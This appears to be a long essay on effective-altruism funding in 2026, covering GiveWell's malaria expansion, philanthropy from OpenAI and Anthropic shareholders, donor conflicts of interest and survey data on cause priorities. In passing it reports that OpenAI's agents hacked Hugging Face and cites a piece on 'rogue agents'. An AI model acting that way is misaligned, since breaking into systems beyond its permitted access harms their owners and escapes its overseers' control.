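Reid made a conventional case for malaria. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015, and cheap ways to prevent and treat it already exist. GiveWell will begin the expansion through a partnership with the Global Fund, which will concentrate the money on a few badly affected countries and on programmes that meet GiveWell's bar. Coefficient Giving used to fund charities directly on GiveWell's advice, but it will give this malaria money to GiveWell, which will make the grants.

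GiveWell will have to increase its grantmaking quickly. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, then at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032. That period ends four years after Coefficient Giving's malaria commitment does, so some of the $2 billion may reach malaria programmes well after 2028.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

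Some critics in effective altruism thought the $1 billion for GiveWell was a mistake. They argued that over the next ten years, donations to AI safety, biosecurity or better farming technology would do far more good in expectation than donations to global health.

Others replied that GiveWell's gain did not come at AI safety's expense, because every budget was rising, and the figures support this. In 2026 Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its AI commitments, more than doubled its biosecurity commitments, and increased its giving to farm animal welfare. It was also expanding its health work outside GiveWell. Government aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries adapt their health systems. The aid cuts also strengthen the case for GiveWell, because they left more good health grants unfunded, although the July announcement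 did not list the cuts as a reason.

The reply shows that AI safety did not lose money, but the critics argued that it could have gained more. Their argument holds only if the AI team could have spent another $1 billion well in 2026. Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. In May 2026, it extended the deadline for applications to its AI team because too few people had applied, according to the recruitment notice *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Grants to GiveWell need little staff time, so cancelling them would not have removed this constraint.

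The constraint may be temporary. The donors intend to give away almost all their wealth during their lifetimes, and a dollar that buys nets in 2026 cannot pay for AI research in 2030. AI commitments almost tripled from 2025 to 2026. At that rate, they would reach about $8 billion in 2028, and the money already promised to GiveWell could then matter a great deal. If the expected new wealth arrives, there may be enough for both AI work and global health. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the next wave of AI safety money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. The expected new wealth also depends partly on those sales.

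### What would count as a trade-off

Budget trends alone don't show whether the causes compete for money, since they can compete while both budgets rise, and one budget can fall for reasons unrelated to the other. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first described a squeeze on global health to support AI and other longtermist work, but it also described its 2025 figures as rough, and data added later changed some of its conclusions. Even accurate totals would not establish why a budget changed, because GiveWell's allocation reacts so strongly to changes in wealth.

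Better evidence would be a good AI grant that Coefficient Giving turned down because it had promised the money to GiveWell, or a bed-net campaign above the health bar that it turned down because the money had gone to AI. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but he gave no examples. The closest known case is from 2023, when Open Philanthropy named the division of money between health and catastrophic risks as one cause of its higher health bar. It did not say how much of the rise came from that division and how much came from lower assets and better health programmes.

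AI and global health grants would be easier to compare if both had to meet the same bar. At 1,000x, Coefficient Giving pays up to $100 for a year of healthy life. If a catastrophe would take 40 such years from the average person, this is $4,000 per life, and $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to save 250,000 people now alive in expectation. That means lowering the chance of human extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or 0.006 points at the old bar of 2,000x. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 0.001 points is below both thresholds. Their assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, applied to the 5% risk in their surveys, gives 0.05 points, which is well above both. Coefficient Giving has not published such a bar for AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether its last AI grant would pass.

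Another fall in the donors' wealth would also help show Coefficient Giving's priorities. GiveWell's allocation fell by 71% after the last one, but easily expanded programmes would lose the most funding in any downturn. The health programmes that Coefficient Giving runs itself would be a fairer comparison, because their returns diminish faster as spending grows, as those of AI research probably do. If Coefficient Giving cut these health programmes while protecting AI grants of similar size, that would be much stronger evidence that it valued AI safety more at the margin.

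## Money from AI companies and the case for AI as a health tool

Much of the new giving that funders expect would come from shares in two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion to give away. If they gave 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Ransohoff thought the yearly sum could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and the donors gave faster, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the new giving could be roughly $40 billion a year, or four or five Gates Foundations. So far the donors have given far less than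 10% a year.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded in 2017, began 2025 with about $14 million. After OpenAI's restructuring that October, it ended the year with shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times, whose report Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The foundation's $167 billion total makes it the largest American charity by assets. It gave about $41 million in 2025.

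The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it planned to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026).

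The disease grants mostly pay for research. Jacob Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* describes more than $100 million for work on Alzheimer's disease at six institutions. Trefethen came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants. Another $125 million or more will create and preserve open datasets for biologists. That sum includes $40 million for a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina (ABC7, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American non-profits exploring uses of AI.

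"AI resilience" is broader than AI safety work. It includes testing models and funding research to make them safer, but also protecting children who use AI and preparing for disease outbreaks. Taylor's note does not divide the $25 billion between resilience and disease, so readers cannot tell how much will go to preventing the kind of catastrophe that worried Karnofsky.

### Should it fund proven health programmes now?

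Some people in effective altruism think the foundation should already be giving away billions. GiveWell and GiveDirectly can use much more money, and the foundation could also fund the best of the more than $20 billion in aid projects that the American government has cut. They think it could give $10 billion this year, about 6% of its assets, while it hires its own experts.

The money would save fewer lives than GiveWell's averages suggest. GiveWell already expects to fund everything it finds above its 6x bar, so extra billions would have to go to programmes below it. The nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at 16x, save a life for about $4,100. A similar programme at 6x would cost about $11,000 per life, so $10 billion would save at most about 900,000 people. That is still a very large number, but reaching it would require charities to find enough programmes that good.

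Sceptics doubt that they could, because evidence about most programmes is thin and Coefficient Giving took more than a decade to learn how to give away $1 billion a year. A funder without that experience would struggle to tell good advisers from bad ones, and very large sums attract fraud. Supporters of faster giving reply that the foundation can hire people with a track record, as it did with Trefethen, and that some waste is worth accepting. If 10% of the money were lost, the cost per life saved would rise from $11,000 to about $12,200.

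I expect the first billion or two to be fairly easy to place, because GiveWell and GiveDirectly already have staff and methods. But even cash transfers need preparation. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that GiveDirectly sends money to mobile phones, which it offers to recipients for about $15 each, and has spent months working out how to supply many more of them. The OpenAI Foundation's own team was still small in August 2026, when it advertised more than 20 jobs, including one for someone to build its grantmaking system.

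### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. The fund received 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses of the fund, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it could address. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so it can give in more ways than a charity could. It has no published timetable for grants.

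About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a programme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds its own. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from the company. Most of these employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many may then put the shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities.

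Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

| Source | Estimated value | Where the money stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | A charity holds it; $1 billion approved in eight months of 2026, partly paid |
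| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | A company owned by Anthropic holds it; no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Depends on what employees give |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding |

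Together these come to about $430 billion, although the values are from different dates. The total is higher than Ransohoff's mainly because the Public Benefit Fund did not exist in May. Giving away 10% of the total each year would supply $43 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 approvals equaled about 0.9% of its assets a year. If all the holders gave at that rate, they would supply about $4 billion a year, a tenth of what Berger described.

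Anthropic has also made smaller commitments as a company, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits to help them use AI, and $200 million for work with the Gates Foundation. It has promised $50 million to non-profits around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of that has gone to a food bank, a toy programme and two other groups.

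None of this shows how the founders will divide their own money between AI safety and global health. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The Economist that global health is becoming a focus for the company, and IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) expects the founders' personal giving to follow. Dario Amodei knows the older debate well, since he wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell's 2011 argument. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) quotes his 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, which called an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. GiveWell's 2024 weights count the death of a child under five as about 1.6 times as bad as that of someone older. A donor who still held Amodei's 2010 view would value bed nets less than GiveWell does.

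### Discovering treatments instead of delivering them

People who build AI often see it as the best health investment available. Bed nets wear out within a few years and someone has to pay for new ones, but once scientists discover a medicine, manufacturers can make it for decades. If AI speeds up research on every disease, even slightly, it could do more good than a large programme that delivers existing treatments.

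At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets saves 200,000 people. If the same sum, spent on AI and biological research, brought forward by one year a vaccine that would end malaria deaths, it would save about 610,000 people, three times as many. A one-in-three chance of gaining that year would therefore be about as good as the nets, and a 15% chance would match programmes at GiveWell's bar, which cost about $11,000 per life. This could attract donors who don't care about the far future, but putting the chance at 15% is as much a guess as most figures for AI safety.

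There is some evidence that AI can speed up the early stages of drug development. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public archive of structures that biologists had measured, and many drug researchers now use such predictions. The same approach might also reduce the number of drugs that fail. According to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), about 90% of candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers could not predict how the body would absorb them. If better predictions cut the failure rate to 80%, twice as many candidates would succeed. Mahajan and Trefethen expect the drug programmes that use protein predictions to benefit patients eventually, so the health gains are still a forecast.

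Diagnosis offers quicker results. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. In some of them, an AI system checked the clinician's decisions for mistakes. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients' reports of how they were doing afterwards did not clearly differ. If such a system cost $1 per visit, it would have to prevent one death in every 5,000 visits to match bed nets at $5,000 per life saved. The error counts alone don't show whether it does. Rhodri Davies, who runs the media platform Why Philanthropy Matters, complained more broadly in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates CEO* (2026) that many of the AI tools funders promote are still largely untested.

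Even a successful discovery takes years to reach patients. An AI system might design a molecule in a day, but researchers still need to test it in people and wait for the results, and then someone has to deliver it. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year despite cheap nets and medicines, and a new vaccine that needed cold storage and several clinic visits could miss many of the same children. In the example above, if the vaccine reached only half the people who needed it, the chance of gaining a year would have to double for the research to match nets.

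Private investors already pay for a great deal of AI development. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, so $1 billion from a foundation would add about 1%. That money would probably make more difference if spent on things investors neglect. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that AI can make progress in parts of mathematics without new observations, but that many advances in medicine will need more data, which no single institution has enough reason to collect and share. One of their grants will try to acquire and publish the records of failed drug programmes so that other researchers can avoid the same mistakes.

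This is a good argument for funding public data but a weaker one for funding AI capabilities in general. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* makes a similar point more bluntly, saying that money is what speeds up medical research and that much of it pays people. Some funding that looks like a bet on AI is therefore ordinary medical research funding, which a donor can compare with other research.

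Broader work on AI capabilities could also add to the danger that AI safety grants are meant to reduce. If $1 billion of such work saved 200,000 lives through better medicine but raised the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, the expected deaths among people alive today would equal the lives saved. A dataset on Alzheimer's is very unlikely to add that much risk, but funding work to make the most capable models stronger might. That risk is no easier to measure than the benefit of an AI safety grant.

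### The Gates Foundation's smaller bet

The Gates Foundation has added AI to its health work without giving up its older priorities of vaccines, nutrition and the health of mothers and children. It planned to spend $9 billion in 2026, slightly more than in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Suzman, treats that amount as a minimum for later years. The foundation intends to spend $200 billion before it closes in 2045.

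In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. That is about $500 million a year, or 6% of its budget, and only part of it is for health. Suzman expects the sum to grow, but he told Bishop that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

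Suzman's view seems right for at least the next few years. An AI adviser can help a nurse recognise malaria, but the patient still needs the medicine. The Gates Foundation pays for vaccines and medicines as well as AI tools, so it can test whether the tools improve programmes that already work. If they don't, it will have lost a small part of its budget. The OpenAI Foundation has described its main programmes almost entirely in terms of what AI can do or the problems it may cause, so it has more to lose if AI helps patients less than it hopes.

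### One market behind both budgets

*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at about $79 billion in October 2026, based on the price investors had last paid privately. A month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of the public share sale, although the founders had not pledged any more shares. Prices can fall just as quickly. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. On the third day of trading, with shares at $87.64, they were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion drop is more than the Gates Foundation plans to spend in a year.

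The Public Benefit Fund's design magnifies gains. If Anthropic's value rises by 50% and the board adds the extra 2%, the fund's stake will grow to 7% of the company and more than double in value. If Anthropic's value falls by half, so will the fund's.

Charities that work on malaria and groups that test AI models may depend on the same few share prices. Both causes lost money in 2022, when Meta's shares fell and FTX collapsed. TNW points out that AI safety faces a particular danger, because if a serious accident caused AI shares to crash, the money for investigating AI would shrink just when people most needed it.

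A fall in AI companies' share prices is probably a smaller problem for AI safety funding than for health funding. These companies will probably be worth most if their systems become very capable very quickly, which is also when safety research is most urgent. If their shares fall because AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, the danger may be less urgent too. The accident TNW describes is an exception, since it would lower share prices while showing that the risk was real. Children need bed nets just as much after a crash, so a donor who supports both causes has more reason to sell shares early for the health budget than for the AI budget.

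Donors could also reduce the danger for both by selling shares gradually and paying for several years of work at once. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that people in effective altruism have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Having several funders helps less if all of them own AI shares.

### Donors who own what they assess

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the company whose risks it pays people to study. If a grantee discovered a problem that took 1% off OpenAI's value, the foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, more than all the grants it had approved by December 2026. This could influence even honest staff, who might prefer research on problems that a company can fix to research suggesting that it should stop. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the AI resilience programme, is a co-founder of OpenAI, and most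 of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic's founders have a similar conflict. Giving away most of their shares would reduce what they personally gain when the company grows, but they could keep their influence over it. According to the company's filing, the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and each can remain part of that arrangement after giving away up to 98% of their shares. A separate trust has the power to appoint most of the board.

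Defenders reply that people who build AI are in a good position to understand its dangers, and that money held for charity cannot make a donor richer. The OpenAI Foundation also announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, one of the advisers on Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, had joined its board. Knowledge and good intentions make bad judgement less likely, but they do not remove the incentive. A foundation that hopes to use its shares to fund a cure for Alzheimer's has an honourable reason to want the share price to rise, and may question that motive less because it is honourable.

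A better reply is that donors can pay for scrutiny without controlling it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, another group that evaluates AI systems, to work on its premises for six days. Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, so OpenAI was not its main funder. Berger told Smith that companies should not regulate themselves, and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Until governments can do more of this work, refusing all money connected with AI might leave much of it undone.

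Coefficient Giving also has such connections. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Berger has denied that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation". Moving the shares deals with personal gain, but the non-profit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

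Grants for bed nets raise this problem much less, since a malaria charity's findings don't affect the price of AI shares. Grants that help charities adopt AI are closer to the donors' business. The OpenAI Foundation lets recipients of its community grants choose any company's tools, or none, which prevents the most obvious abuse. The safest way to fund AI safety would be to give money for several years, with no right to take it back, to an organisation that owns no AI shares and chooses its own grants. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern its Public Benefit Fund, but the company wholly owns the fund, so it does not yet offer that kind of independence.

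## Individual donors and totals across funders

Most of the money from AI companies has yet to reach any charity, but tens of thousands of people already give through organisations connected with effective altruism. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counts roughly 86,000 in 2025, up from 69,000 in 2024, though this includes some people more than once. Most of these donors have no staff to expand or foundation budget to plan, so their choices help show whether the split between health and AI extends beyond the largest funders.

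### What people rank highest and where they give

The first large survey of people in effective altruism, .impact and Charity Science's *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, found little interest in AI. It covers 813 people who considered themselves part of the movement. Poverty was their most popular cause. The top three recipients of their donations were charities recommended by GiveWell, and MIRI came fourth.

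One commenter thought the survey's sample was too biased to use. LessWrong had advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed its members about it, so LessWrong readers were probably overrepresented. But they tended to care more about AI than others in the movement did, so the bias would have made AI look more popular than it was. It can't explain why poverty came first.

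By 2024, survey respondents rated the two causes about equally. Around 70% of the roughly 1,850 people who answered that year's survey called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said so of global health and poverty (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). When asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 35.0% to longtermist causes and 36.6% to work that helps people in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave more to longtermist causes (38.9%, compared with 29.6% for near-term work for people), while less engaged respondents gave more to near-term work for people (45.8%, compared with 29.7% for longtermist causes).

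The survey last asked people where they gave in 2020. Rethink Priorities' *4 Donation* gives these totals for the previous year:

| Cause | Reported donations in 2019 | Share of respondents giving to it |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | $1,703,870 | 62% |
| Animals | $645,086 | 27% |
| Long-term future and AI | $418,403 | 18% |
| Building the movement | $330,910 | 17% |

Respondents in 2020 ranked AI risk and global poverty about equally, yet they reported giving four times as much to poverty. The true gap may be smaller. Only about 430 of the 2,056 respondents named a recipient, and the table covers $3.1 million of the $10.7 million that respondents gave. The long-term and AI row counts gifts to just two recipients, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Because 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the money, a few more large gifts to AI research could have closed the gap.

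Some of the gap is probably real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people failed to act on their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is the most important problem may take a job in AI safety instead of donating to it. A donor with $500 may also reason that Open Philanthropy already funds the best AI groups, and that bed nets can always use more money. The survey asked how the whole movement should use its resources, not where one more small donation would do the most good.

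### Funds offered side by side

EA Funds lets donors choose among four funds on one website: global health, animal welfare, the long-term future, and the effective altruism movement's own organisations. Its *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, but the number of grants is weak evidence of what donors preferred. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so dozens of its grants can add up to the same amount as one large health grant. The database also records what the fund managers paid out, which can differ from what donors gave in the same year.

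Giving What We Can also offers donors funds for several causes, including GiveWell's funds, two for animals and two for catastrophic risks. It moved about $30 million in 2025. Its options include the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is run by Longview Philanthropy, an organization that otherwise mainly advises very wealthy donors. According to Longview, 2,171 people gave this fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. So some small donors choose to fund work on AI and other catastrophic risks, though they supply little of the money.

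Moore's estimates for 2025 show how the division changes without the two largest organisations. GiveWell's figure excludes the money it received from Coefficient Giving.

| Money counted | Total | Health | Catastrophic risks | Animals | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $2bn | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Without Coefficient Giving | $980m | 70% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Without Coefficient Giving or GiveWell | $490m | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

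Donors can't give to AI work through GiveWell, so the last row is the best guide to how people give when they have a choice. Donors in that row gave about twice as much to health as to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics and nuclear war. Founders Pledge, which works with entrepreneurs, accounts for $180 million of the row's $490 million, so the row doesn't mainly describe people giving a few hundred dollars.

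### A fund for AI risk

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds. An outside tally assigns about $29 million of this to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity.

In 2025 twelve "recommenders" helped Tallinn choose his grants. They read the applications, and each drew a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grew. In an invented example, a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 and the second at 4. For group B the values are 6 and 5. With $300,000 to spend, this recommender would give $100,000 to A and $200,000 to B, always choosing the highest remaining value. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one allocate more of his money. Software then calculates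 the grants from all these curves. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

This is the same marginal reasoning that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving use, but the curves record the recommenders' judgements, and nobody has to convert them into lives saved. The process also doesn't require the recommenders to agree. It divided them into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three each, Fairness and Freedom. MIRI received $1.607 million, of which the Freedom Track recommended $1.561 million and the Main Track $46,000. When the software averaged the curves of all twelve recommenders to allocate a separate sum, MIRI got none of it. A few enthusiastic recommenders can therefore secure a large grant for a group even if the others are unenthusiastic, which suits a funder hoping for rare successes.

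Tallinn had chosen humanity's long-term survival as the purpose of the Survival and Flourishing Fund before any recommender assessed grants, so the fund did not have to show that its grants were better than bed nets. At $4,100 per life, the $34.33 million it granted would have saved about 8,400 people if spent on bed nets. For 2026 the fund planned a main track of $10–20 million. It also added smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, but none for health in poor countries.

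### Adding up the money

The 2024 figures below come from Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, and the 2025 figures come from Moore. The dollar amounts are their rounded percentages multiplied by their rounded totals.

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | $600m | $1bn |
| Catastrophic risks | $240m | $600m |
| Charities that support other charities | $120m | no separate figure |
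| Animal welfare | $84m | $200m |
| Climate | $72m | $100m |
| **Total, including unclassified** | **$1.2bn** | **$2bn** |

Health giving grew by about two-thirds, while giving for catastrophic risks appears to have grown by 150%. Part of the increase for catastrophic risks is probably due to a change in how grants were labeled. The 2024 estimates imply that Open Philanthropy spent about $130 million on all catastrophic risks, but its own total for AI alone was $168 million. Some AI money, such as grants for training researchers, was probably counted in the row for charities that support others. If that whole row belonged under catastrophic risks, the category would have grown from $360 million to $600 million, also by two-thirds.

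Much of the growth in health came from GiveWell's other donors, whose giving roughly doubled to $490 million. A reader pointed out that the United States cut foreign aid that same year. Moore replied that it was unclear how much the cuts had contributed.

The 2025 total leaves out several funders that did not share their figures, including Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. These two give mainly or partly to AI safety, so that year's figure for catastrophic risks is probably too low. For 2024, Moore and Hoeijmakers list Macroscopic among the funders that moved more than $30 million, but they had no good figure for the Astralis Foundation or Generation Pledge. Longview's staff also report directing more than $60 million in 2025, about twice what Moore lists. Moore and Hoeijmakers exclude the Gates Foundation from the health total because they don't know how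 much of its giving would meet their standard. If even a tenth of its $9 billion annual budget did, the health total would nearly double.

Trace, a database from the funding platform Manifund, combines grant records from more than twenty sources. However, AI assigns most of its cause labels, and the database includes guesses for funders that publish nothing. Manifund warns users about both limitations.

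All of these sums are small compared with government aid. The United States used to spend about $15 billion a year on global health, according to Moore and Hoeijmakers. The movement's $1 billion for health in 2025 was about 7% of that, and a smaller share of aid worldwide. GiveWell's researchers forecast that the United States might cut its health aid in half. If all the money for catastrophic risks had gone to health instead, it would have replaced about 8% of a cut that size.

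### Is the movement funding itself?

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) argues that effective altruism has become a way for a tech-industry subculture to support its own members. It says AI safety money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships staffed by people from the same community. Its main evidence is that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health and development.

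Moore's estimate supports the first of those two figures. Moore attributes about half of Coefficient Giving's roughly $1 billion, or $500 million, to catastrophic risks. But he attributes about 35%, or $350 million, to health, which is more than twice Jacobin's figure. Jacobin used a website that relies on what funders publish, according to Foerster (2026) in *EA Grants Database*, and Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant. Missing grants could explain up to $160 million of the difference, and the rest may come from how each source classifies work such as medical research. On Moore's figures, Coefficient Giving spent about 1.4 times as much on catastrophic risks as on health, compared with 3.3 times on Jacobin's.

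Jacobin also judges a whole movement by one funder. Adding the $490 million that GiveWell moved for other donors brings the two organisations' health total to about $840 million, well above the $500 million for catastrophic risks. Across all the funders Moore counts, health received about half the money in both 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to GiveWell's recommendations reached $1 billion in July, four months before Jacobin's article, and it added $3.5 billion for later years on 30 November, a week after the article. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, published the month before the article, Olvera (2026) cites an estimate that GiveWell's work has saved about 340,000 lives.

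Still, health funding could keep growing while more of the remaining money went to people inside the movement. Melanie Basnak (2025), who runs Coefficient Giving's grants to fundraising and careers groups, wrote that the movement's growing focus on catastrophic risks was making things harder for groups concerned with health. The people who recommend grants can also lead the groups that receive them. MIRI's two leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that gave MIRI $1.6 million, although the Main Track, on which they sat, recommended only $46,000 of it.

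The clearest case of the effective altruism movement funding itself is the $120 million that went in 2024 to charities that support other charities. That was about a tenth of the total, and some of it came back through fundraising. Open Philanthropy wanted the fundraising groups it supported to raise at least $2 for every dollar it gave them. AI safety grants are harder to classify. Olvera, who has worked in the field, writes that many people now join it because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Grants to them would count as self-funding only if every AI safety researcher belonged to the movement. The totals by cause don't record who the recipients are, so they can't show whether these grants were self-funding.

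Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test of funding neglected problems, since Anthropic's share sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. But investors were mostly paying for a business that builds and sells AI, so the valuation doesn't show that safety work is well funded, just as the value of oil companies doesn't show that climate charities have enough money. Jacobin's stronger argument is that much safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which would reduce the value of such grants even if nobody in the movement benefited from them.

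### Which arguments changed people's minds

Totals by cause show how much donors gave, but not why. A donor may give to AI safety because of an expected-value calculation, a friend who works in the field or a frightening news story.

Surveys offer some indirect evidence. Rethink Charity reported from the 2019 survey that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Roughly a quarter of all respondents had therefore stopped putting poverty first. This suggests that people changed their minds after joining, but the survey could not include people who had left, some of whom may have left because they disagreed with the new priorities.

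The 2024 survey covered the arguments more directly. People who accepted longtermism, were comfortable with low-probability bets, or thought donors should be neutral about risk tended to rate AI higher. So did people who were less willing to defer to mainstream experts. These are many of the points on which Karnofsky and his critics had disagreed since 2010. But the survey cannot show whether these views led people to rate AI higher or the other way around. Someone might worry about AI first and find longtermism more convincing as a result. A direct test would show randomly chosen donors different arguments and record where they gave.

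Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating for AI risk rose while agreement with longtermism fell slightly, which is a reason to doubt that longtermism caused the rise. One reader of the results wondered why anyone still calls AI a longtermist cause, since many people in the movement now expect the danger within ten years. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may have convinced more of them of the danger than any philosophical argument did.
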